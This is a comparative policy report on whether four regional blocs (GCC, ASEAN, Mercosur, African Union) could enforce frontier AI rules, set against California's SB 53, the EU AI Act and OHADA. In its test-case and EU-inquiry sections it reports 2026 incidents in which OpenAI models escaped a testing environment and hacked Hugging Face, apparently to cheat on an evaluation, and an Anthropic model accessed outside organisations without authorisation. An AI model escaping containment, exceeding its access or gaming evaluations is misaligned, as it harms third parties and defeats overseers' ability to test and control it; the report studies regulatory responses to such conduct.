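# What the Gulf, ASEAN, Mercosur and African Union records show about enforcing shared frontier AI rules

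## Frontier AI rules and the four regional blocs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2024, the European Union and several American states have passed laws requiring these companies to assess, reduce and report their models' severe risks, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks without human direction. Frontier AI rules consist of these duties and an authority that can check compliance and punish violations.

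A regional bloc is a group of neighbouring states that adopts common rules under a treaty. Four of the best known outside Europe are the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Mercosur in South America, and the African Union (AU). They have worked for decades on common rules in fields such as customs, medicines and pollution, without the powers that the European Union holds over its members. None of the five companies has its headquarters in any of these blocs. To enforce frontier AI rules, a bloc would have to get its member states to act, and those states would then have to get a foreign company to comply.

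### What the laws require of developers

The content of frontier AI rules is by now fairly settled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses its models for dangerous capabilities and takes measures against the risks it finds. Nearly all add protection for model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model, and many require incident reports. The texts differ much more in which models and harms they cover.

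California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good worked example because New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The heavier duties fall only on "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

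A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

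The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. By default, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks of using its models internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Breaching any of these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to recover. The company chooses and writes down which tests to run and what level of risk is too high, because the act prescribes neither.

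The compute threshold is the weakest part of the design. It has the great advantage of letting developers work out before training starts whether the law will apply. But CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, a range that the EU's AI Act covers but SB 53 does not. In December 2026, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic had disclosed that most of its models that year stayed at or below 10²⁶. Another user replied that the company's largest models could still be above the threshold, but a capable model can evidently fall below it.

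*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model compresses text before its later training, and finds drawbacks in that too. California will have its Department of Technology recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. A bloc would find updating harder, because if its members wrote the number into a treaty, they might all have to consent to each update.

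### The five powers of an enforcer

To enforce duties like these on a developer, an authority must be able to demand information, test models, order fixes, restrict market access, and impose fines. SB 53 grants some of these powers but not others.

Information matters most at the start, because the developer holds nearly everything an authority would want to see (risk assessments, test results, logs of what a model did). SB 53 obtains this information through publication and reporting, though companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has wanted more than that. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that he opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then served a subpoena to compel further details about the security of its models.

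The power to test matters because a company's risk assessment is its own account of its own product. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by CSIS, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". Illinois has gone furthest among US states. Its law requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first version of New York's law had a similar requirement, but the legislature dropped it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). These audits check whether a company complies with its obligations. Testing the model itself for dangerous capabilities is a different and more technical job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US federal body that does this testing, relies on agreements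 with five companies.

If a test reveals a danger, someone must be able to order a change to the model or its safeguards. SB 53 gives no agency that power. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that state law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, and that Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But in September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on kill switches, embedded auditors and mandatory independent verification, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a new bill meant to slow AI development.

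The strongest power a regulator has over a company that wants customers is to keep its model off the market. New York at first forbade large developers to deploy a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that ban but forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns it and paying a fee. The requirement is modest, but it makes market access depend on dealing with the regulator, and a bloc with little other bargaining power might well want to copy it.

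Fines are the easiest power to write into a law, and in these states they are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large company. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations. Fines this small are unlikely to deter a frontier developer unless they are combined with the other powers.

There is a reasonable case for starting with rules this light. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that governments that regulate too early may entrench bad policy, while those that wait may leave people exposed; a law that mainly produces evidence eases this dilemma. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This approach is attractive for blocs whose members have few AI specialists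 because reading a report takes far less expertise than testing a model, though they would still need someone who can tell when a report is wrong.

### The four blocs

Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates founded the GCC in Abu Dhabi on 25 May 1981, according to the United Nations' treaty record, *Charter of the Co-operation Council for the Arab States of the Gulf* (1981). The same six are its members today. Its highest body is the Supreme Council of heads of state, which holds one regular session a year. A Ministerial Council and a Secretariat General in Riyadh sit below it. The charter, as published by the GCC, gives each member one vote and requires decisions of substance to have the unanimous approval of the states taking part in the vote. Large plans tend to be referred back to member governments. At the December 2025 summit, for example, the Supreme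 Council directed that a proposal on joint Gulf action be sent to the member states for study under their own procedures, according to the GCC statement.

ASEAN is the oldest of the four under its present name. The printed edition of the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (ASEAN, 2018) gives its founding date as 8 August 1967 and lists ten members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Timor-Leste became the eleventh in October 2025. Heads of state or government meet in the ASEAN Summit, and ministers meet in a Coordinating Council and in bodies for particular fields. A Secretariat in Jakarta supports them. ASEAN makes decisions by consultation and consensus. The charter obliges members to take "all necessary measures", including domestic legislation, to carry out its provisions. Serious breaches go to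 the Summit, which also decides by consensus.

Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay created Mercosur with the Treaty of Asunción in 1991. Venezuela joined in 2012, but the founders suspended it a few years later. Bolivia became a full member in 2024. A protocol signed at Ouro Preto in 1994 gave the bloc three organs that can take binding decisions: the Council of the Common Market (made up of foreign and economy ministers), the Common Market Group, and a Trade Commission. In their 1998 Argentine law article, *The Relationship Between the Laws Derived from the Organs of Mercosur*, Albarracin, Aguzin and Degiorgio stress that all three are intergovernmental. Governments make the decisions by consensus, and these bind the member states but do not automatically become domestic law.

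The African Union is by far the largest of the four blocs, with 55 member states. It began work in 2002 under its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, and replaced the Organisation of African Unity, which dated from 1963. Its highest body is the Assembly of heads of state and government. An Executive Council of ministers prepares and follows up the Assembly's decisions, and a Commission in Addis Ababa is the secretariat. The Assembly seeks consensus but may decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails. It can therefore adopt a text over the objections of a few members, though an AU treaty still binds only the states that ratify it.

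### From adoption to compliance

Harmonisation means making the laws of several states the same, or close enough that compliance in one counts in the others. It does not require a bloc. New York took its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois so alike that they amount to a national standard in practice. Yet a developer that reports an incident on the tenth day will satisfy California and break the law in the other two states, which allow 72 hours. A company can comply in all three by always meeting the strictest deadline, but it is harder to deal with a difference where one state requires an audit and its neighbour does not.

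A bloc's common rule has to pass through four links before it changes what a company does, and harmonisation can fail at every one.

| Link | What has to happen | How harmonisation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Member states agree on a text | A reluctant member blocks it or gets it reduced to advice |
| Ratification or incorporation | Each state consents to a treaty, or turns a decision of the bloc into domestic law | Some states never do it, do it years late or change the wording |
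| Application | A national authority receives powers, staff and money, and uses them | The law exists but nobody enforces it, or authorities read it differently |
| Compliance | Developers change their conduct | A company ignores the rule, or meets it only on paper |

On AI, the blocs are near the top of this table. For the GCC, ASEAN and the AU, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists only strategies, guides, white papers and technical standards.

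The second link takes two forms, ratification and incorporation. Ratification is a state's formal consent to a treaty, and a treaty usually enters into force only once a set number of states have ratified it. Incorporation is the national act that turns a bloc's rule into domestic law. In Mercosur, Article 42 of the Ouro Preto protocol makes the organs' decisions obligatory and adds that states will incorporate them "when it is necessary", each by its own procedures. Albarracin and colleagues argued that a decision could apply directly, without a national act, if the organ clearly had power over the subject, the text was complete enough to use as it stood, and no national rule already covered the matter. They also held that a state which fails to incorporate a decision acts unlawfully, but conceded that the protocol left open what happens where no deadline applies. Even incorporated rules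 may not have the same effect in every state. At the time they wrote, the constitutions of Argentina and Paraguay placed treaties above ordinary statutes, while those of Brazil and Uruguay left the ranking to judges, who had ruled both ways.

For frontier AI, the last two links deserve as much attention as the second. Member states' customs officers apply a bloc's common tariff at the border, but a rule on model testing takes effect only if a national authority knows what to ask for and a company on another continent chooses to respond.

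### A test case

Suppose a developer based outside a bloc sells access to a frontier model in every member state. The developer's data centre is in one member, the host state. The model's agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, break into computer systems in another member, the injured state, and cause a serious security incident. The injured state wants the logs, a test of the model, a fix, a suspension of sales until the fix works, and a fine.

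In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also covers incidents involving Google, Anthropic and Meta. California said that the OpenAI hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), largely because the act defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The same hack was reportable under the EU's AI Act (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), though future ones may not be.

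OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, responded by asking California to extend the law to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. The attorney general sued the company in November, four months after the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). California could sue a company headquartered in San Francisco, but the injured state in the test case has the company's customers on its soil and perhaps not its offices or machines.

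## Supranational power and what the EU does with it

If the injured state in the test case belonged to the European Union, it could turn to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which holds all five of an enforcer's powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a frontier developer's records, test its models, require fixes, take a model off the market in all 27 member states, and fine the company. It has these powers because the EU is supranational, meaning it can make and apply law that binds its members, and the people and firms within them, without needing each member's consent each time.

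The EU's supranational power consists of direct effect, primacy, majority voting, a body that can sue member states, and a court that can fine them. Another bloc could adopt some of these without the rest.

### The parts of supranational power

Direct effect means that people and firms can rely on a bloc's rule in a national court even if their state has done nothing to carry it out. The principle goes back to a customs dispute over a chemical that the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported from West Germany in September 1960. Dutch customs charged a duty of 8%. The company argued that the rate had been 3% when the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, came into force, and that Article 12 of the treaty forbade any increase. A Dutch tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether a company could invoke the article at all.

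The Belgian, Dutch and German governments argued that it could not, because the treaty placed obligations on states and left it to them to act. The court's Advocate General also advised that Article 12 imposed a duty only on member states. The Commission replied that it would be "paradoxical and shocking" if individuals had protection against every breach of Community law except a breach by a state. The European Court of Justice ruled for the company in *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963). It held that the Community was "a new legal order of international law" whose subjects included member states and their nationals. It also held that the Commission's right to sue a defaulting state did not deprive individuals of their right to go to a national court.

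The ruling greatly increased the number of potential enforcers, since any importer with a customs bill could now enforce the treaty. Albarracin and colleagues cite the view that courts had already accepted, since the 1920s, that a sufficiently specific treaty can bind individuals directly. The European court added that Community law, and no longer each state's constitution, determined when this happened.

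Primacy means that the bloc's rule prevails over conflicting national law, including laws passed later. The European Court of Justice established it in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964), a case that Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer, brought over the nationalisation of Italy's electricity industry. According to the reasoning reproduced in the case summary *Flaminio Costa v ENEL (Procedure)*, states had accepted the common system on the understanding that the others would too, so none could legislate its way out afterwards. National constitutional courts, notably those of Germany and Poland, have never accepted primacy without limits. But without primacy, direct effect would achieve little, because a host state that wanted to attract data centres could pass a statute exempting a developer from the bloc's AI rules.

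Under majority voting, no single state can veto the adoption of a law. Most EU laws need approval from the European Parliament and from ministers in the Council of the EU representing at least 55% of member states and 65% of the population. Once adopted, a law also binds the states that voted against it.

If a state breaks EU law, the Commission can bring an infringement action. It sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion setting a deadline, and then takes the state to the Court of Justice. The founding treaty gave the Commission this right, but until the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993, the court could only declare that a state was in breach. Now, if the state ignores a judgment, the Commission can return to court and ask for a lump sum or a penalty that grows until the state complies.

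How much a state has to do depends on the type of law. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive binds states to a result by a deadline and leaves each to choose the means and pass its own legislation. Albarracin and colleagues regard the deadline as the essential feature of a directive. They cite *Francovich*, in which the Court of Justice held that people harmed by a state's failure to implement a directive can claim damages from that state.

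The AI Act is a regulation, so its duties on developers apply without 27 national parliaments having to pass laws. Some of its provisions still depend on national action. For example, each state must name the authorities that will enforce parts of the act. The court can fine a state in its first judgment for failing to report how it has put a directive into national law, but, oddly, this power does not cover regulations. A state that neglects its duties under the AI Act can therefore lose one case before it risks any fine.

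### Duties and powers under the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for frontier AI. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold now under review. The act lets the Commission amend the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, which largely avoids the difficulty of updating a threshold written into a treaty.

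Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model (*Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD). They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Most leading Western developers have signed it, but Meta has not (Bertuzzi, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

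The EU's rules are close in substance to California's SB 53, but they differ in what the authority can do. The Commission's powers correspond almost exactly to the five things the injured state wanted in the test case.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information, and a company that sends incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. Article 92 lets the Commission test a company's model or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are looking at, which matters because a developer that can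 watch a test can learn how to pass the next one.

The injured state also wanted a fix, and a suspension of sales until the fix worked. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses, although the article calls these measures requests. It can also accept a remedy the provider offers and make it legally binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has found an infringement on a first look and there is a risk of serious damage.

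The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. California's maximum is far smaller. In the EU, a company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

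The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does this work for the whole EU. Christoph contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which depends on national authorities in 27 countries for enforcement, some of which are inconsistent and lack resources. The drawback for a member state is that it cannot act alone against the developer of a general-purpose model. A state that is harmed may ask the Commission to use its powers, but the Commission decides whether and when to do so.

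### The first inquiries and the research exemption

The Commission had reason to use its powers almost at once. On 31 July 2026, two days before the powers took effect, officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacks by the companies' models, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. These included OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

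Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in Dublin in October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. They could also be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

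By then California's attorney general had already sued OpenAI. The Commission's much stronger powers have not so far produced a faster result, though the comparison is a little unfair, because those powers began only in August and a request for information is a use of them.

A bigger obstacle may be that the AI Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face hack. Some lawyers conclude that the act does not cover such a model. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, cites Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model until they go on the market, and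 Article 2(8), which excludes pre-market research from the act's scope. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* also says the act generally does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from the exception for internal use, a condition that Weil's answer omits. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they never release it. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds four ways to read the act as covering internally deployed models and tests them against objections. The research exception is among the most complicated of these objections. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another route, treating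 the hacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that staff use every day to write code than for one still being tested, because its answer on internal use concerns models that a company has built into a system and deployed. The word "development" in Article 55 helps the Commission more, since a duty to assess risks from development would mean little if it began only on the day of release. But the article applies to providers of models with systemic risk, and a judge could still find that an unreleased model is not legally such a model. Given that doubt, a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover has a strong reason to litigate.

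If it does, the Court of Justice can give an answer that holds in all 27 states. In a bloc without a common court, the same sentence could cover a research model in one member state and exempt it in another.

### The four blocs against the same list

The founding texts of the four blocs grant very little supranational power. The table covers the GCC Charter, the ASEAN Charter, Mercosur's Ouro Preto Protocol and the AU's Constitutive Act, but excludes later agreements on courts.

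| Part of supranational power | GCC | ASEAN | Mercosur | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | No provision | No; members pass their own laws | Only as far as national law allows | No provision |
| Primacy | No provision | No provision | Depends on each constitution | No provision |
| Majority voting on substance | No; unanimity of those voting | No; consensus, unless the Summit chooses another method | No; consensus with all members present | Yes; two-thirds if consensus fails |
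| A body that can sue members | None | None | None | None |
| A court that can fine members | None | None | None | A court, but no stated power to fine |

The African Union comes closest to the EU on voting. The Assembly's rules of procedure use the EU's terms, distinguishing regulations, which apply in all member states, from directives, which set an objective and leave the means to national authorities. But under the same rules, states must still take the measures needed to implement a regulation, and the Constitutive Act gives the AU Commission no right to sue a state that does not. Outvoting a government therefore has limited effect, because that government still has to implement the decision.

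In the other three blocs, members keep their veto on matters of substance. The GCC settles only procedural questions by majority, and ASEAN can use another way of deciding only if its leaders first agree to it. Mercosur's protocol also requires every member to incorporate a decision before it takes effect. Under Article 40, states notify the secretariat when they have done so, and the decision enters into force in all of them at once, thirty days after the secretariat announces that the last has finished. This prevents a rule from applying in only some states, but it also lets one slow member delay the rule for all, and Mercosur's record of incorporation is poor.

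Mercosur is the most telling case because its founders had the European model to follow. Caichiolo (2019), in *Mercosur*, notes that the bloc received technical assistance from the EU in its early years and aimed to be a common market by the end of 1994. Almost three decades after its foundation, it was still an imperfect customs union. Its members, Brazil above all, had preferred admitting new states to deepening their commitments. National constitutions do not fully explain this. As Albarracin and colleagues point out, Argentina's constitution has since 1994 allowed Congress to delegate powers to supranational organisations on terms of reciprocity and equality, though Congress must do so expressly and by a special majority. Argentina could therefore join a supranational Mercosur if its neighbours accepted the same terms, but the governments have not agreed to create one.

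To measure such differences, Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues scored 76 international organisations from 0 to 1 on delegation and pooling in the Measure of International Authority, published in 2017. Delegation is the authority that states hand to bodies they do not directly control, such as a secretariat that drafts proposals or a court that settles disputes. Pooling is the authority that states exercise together after giving up their individual vetoes. It is higher where a majority can decide, where the decision is binding, and where it takes effect without each state's ratification. The researchers code these features separately for several kinds of decision, including budgets, policy, treaty amendments and the admission of members, and then combine them.

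By these criteria, the GCC, ASEAN and Mercosur pool little authority over policy. The African Union pools more, but much less when a decision takes the form of a treaty that states must ratify. The EU does a good deal of both. The measure is based on written rules, so a court that nobody uses can still raise an organisation's score. It best shows what a bloc's institutions are allowed to do, and enforcement requires more than that authority.

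Pooling and delegation solve different problems in regulating frontier AI. Pooling lets a bloc adopt a rule over a reluctant member's objections, while delegation gives someone the job of reading a developer's risk assessment and contacting the company when it looks wrong. If a bloc pooled without delegating, its rules would bind everyone but nobody would check on the companies.

### OHADA's uniform business law

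The Organisation for the Harmonisation of Business Law in Africa, known by its French initials OHADA, shows what a group of states can do with only some of the EU's institutions and powers. Its 17 members are mostly French-speaking countries in West and Central Africa. Under a 1993 treaty, they adopt "uniform acts" on subjects such as company law, insolvency, debt recovery and arbitration.

Article 10 of the treaty makes these acts directly applicable in every member state and puts them above conflicting national law, whether earlier or later. OHADA's founding treaty therefore contains both of the principles that the European court had to develop in cases about customs duties and electricity bills. A Common Court of Justice and Arbitration in Abidjan hears final appeals on the uniform acts in place of the national supreme courts. If it overturns a judgment, it decides the case itself instead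 of sending it back, which gives national courts less opportunity to resist.

Yet OHADA's member states kept control over the content of its laws, although they gave up control over how those laws are applied. Its Council of Ministers can adopt a uniform act only by a unanimous vote of the states present and voting, though an abstention does not block it. OHADA also has no commission that can take a member state to court and no court that can fine one.

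The arrangement suits business law because the people who benefit from the rules also enforce them. A bank that wants to seize collateral will hire a lawyer and cite the uniform act, and no official has to notice the problem first. The results have been weaker where the treaty relies on governments. A uniform act can define a criminal offence, but Article 5 leaves each state to set the penalty, and several took years to do so, which left the offences with little deterrent effect in the meantime.

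Frontier AI rules resemble the criminal provisions more than the debt rules. A developer owes its risk assessments and incident reports mainly to a public authority, and hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it has done them properly. The victim of a cyberattack by an AI agent might sue afterwards, if it could find out which model was responsible, but nobody has a private claim when a company fails to run a dangerous-capability test. A bloc that copied OHADA would therefore get its rules into national law, but it would still need an inspector to check that developers comply.

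The comparison has other limits. Most OHADA members inherited a French-style civil law system, so their courts already worked in similar ways when they adopted a common text. The members of the African Union and ASEAN have no such common starting point. Business law also had decades of settled practice behind it when OHADA's members began, whereas a uniform act on frontier AI might need changing before every member had published it. Requiring unanimity is therefore much harder to tolerate for a compute threshold than for a law that lasts twenty years.

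### Where the EU falls short

The EU's record under the AI Act shows the limits of legal power. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce their share of the act, and many missed the deadline. A year later, as enforcement began, the Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement would depend on authorities being "properly designated and adequately resourced". These authorities oversee most AI systems whose maker did not also build the underlying model, and they enforce many of the act's prohibitions. Direct effect can bind companies from the date a rule applies, but governments must still hire the officials who check compliance.

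The EU also postponed part of the law. The duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards and testing arrangements that companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became law in July, amended the act to move the start to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

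The failure was at least orderly, because the EU changed the deadline by law for every member at once and companies knew the new dates. When an intergovernmental bloc falls behind, its members tend to do so at different paces, and companies may not know which rules apply where. The postponement also did not change the frontier duties. The part of the AI Act that the Commission enforces itself started on time, while the parts that needed national authorities or new standards had problems.

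Even the Commission's part has weaknesses that no treaty can fix. Christoph describes the unit overseeing models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of outside evaluators as smaller still. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but Bertuzzi notes that it competes for specialists with companies that can pay far more. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews the danger was that the US administration would treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. A bloc smaller than the 27-country EU will have to weigh that risk even more carefully before fining a company.

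### Whether a bloc needs this power

Supranational power is not enough to enforce frontier AI rules. The EU has all five parts but still lacks staff, some national authorities and a settled answer on research models.

It is harder to say whether a bloc needs such power, but it does not need the full set. OHADA applies a common set of laws across 17 countries without majority voting or fines on states. The EU removed most of its internal trade barriers before its court could fine any member. The American states that copied California's law needed no common institution, although they can rely on American courts to reach American companies. If every member of a bloc passed the same law and had a capable regulator, the bloc would need no power over them.

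The last condition is the hardest to meet. Few states in the four blocs could staff an office able to test a frontier model, and a developer might reasonably ignore a threat from one small country acting alone. A common authority would let members share specialists and represent more customers. It would need delegated power to demand information from companies, arrange tests, and recommend or order restrictions on sales. It would need much less power to punish states, provided its orders took effect without a separate national act each time. Infringement actions matter most where national governments do the enforcing, as with the EU's high-risk rules, so a bloc that cannot sue its members would do well to leave them as few steps as possible.

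Such an authority would be supranational in one narrow field, and the member states could create it without accepting majority voting or a general doctrine of primacy. They would still have to agree to it once and ratify the agreement. African states have done this for competition law through the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), whose competition authority can deal with companies directly.

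## What the four blocs have agreed on AI

None of the four blocs has created a common authority for frontier AI. Since 2023 they have adopted guides, strategies and declarations on AI, nearly all voluntary, and two digital trade treaties that cover AI only briefly. None is known to place a duty on frontier model makers. ASEAN has done the most. Its ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a binding treaty that covers AI, in Manila on 14 November 2026, without first publishing the text.

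### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott, the political scientist Robert Keohane and three colleagues, proposes grading agreements on obligation, precision and delegation. The labels "binding" and "voluntary" leave out much of what determines whether anyone can enforce an agreement.

Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds those who accept it. A treaty article under which members "shall" report incidents creates a much stronger obligation than a declaration that encourages them to do so. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is precise, while a call for "trustworthy" AI leaves the required conduct almost entirely undefined. Delegation is the authority that states give a third party, such as a court or a regulator,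 to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Hooghe and Marks use "delegation" for the powers of a whole organisation, but Abbott and colleagues apply it to a single rule or agreement.

An agreement can be binding but vague, like a treaty that obliges its members to "endeavour to cooperate", or precise but voluntary, like a technical standard that specifies every step of a test. The EU's AI Act scores high on obligation and delegation, but its duties on frontier developers are fairly general, so a code of practice has to fill in the detail.

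Abbott and colleagues designed these measures for commitments between states, so an agreement could score high on all of them and still place no obligations on companies. They also defined legalisation by the form of the rules and treated their effect on behaviour as a separate question.

### ASEAN's guides

ASEAN's first document on AI was deliberately mild. *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (Reuters, October 2023) described a confidential draft as business-friendly and as a setback for the EU, which was pushing for rules worldwide that aligned with its own. ASEAN adopted the final version, the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, in February 2024. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao (2025) called it a "baseline standard" that balances the technology's economic advantages against its risks.

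The guide is for companies and other organisations that build or use AI commercially. It lists seven principles, including transparency, fairness, safety and accountability, then covers who in the company is responsible for a system, how far a person should be involved in its decisions, how to manage data and models, and what to tell customers. It includes a template for assessing risks. It also makes recommendations to governments, such as training workers and setting up a regional working group on AI governance.

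The guide scores zero on obligation because a company can ignore all of this without breaching anything. It scores moderately on precision because the template's questions are concrete, and zero on delegation because no outside body checks the answers.

The 2024 guide mainly concerned what it called traditional AI, meaning systems that classify or predict. In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers approved an expanded guide on generative AI and a Responsible AI Roadmap that runs to 2030. The expanded guide names six risks: mistakes that people trust because the system seems human, false information, deepfakes and other malicious uses, infringement of intellectual property, leaks of private data, and bias. "Malicious uses" could be read to cover a cyberattack, but the list has no entry for biological weapons or for a model that escapes its developer's control.

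The expanded guide's policy recommendations come closer to frontier AI rules. They include incident reporting, third-party testing, and research into alignment, which means keeping a system's behaviour in line with human intentions. They cover most of the topics an ASEAN government would need for its own version of California's SB 53, but the government would have to set the deadlines, thresholds and penalties itself.

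### The AI Safety Network

The ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE, is the closest thing to an AI safety institution that any of the four blocs has agreed to build. In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration establishing it. In the opening lines published by ASEAN (2025), members reaffirm a shared interest in unlocking AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks".

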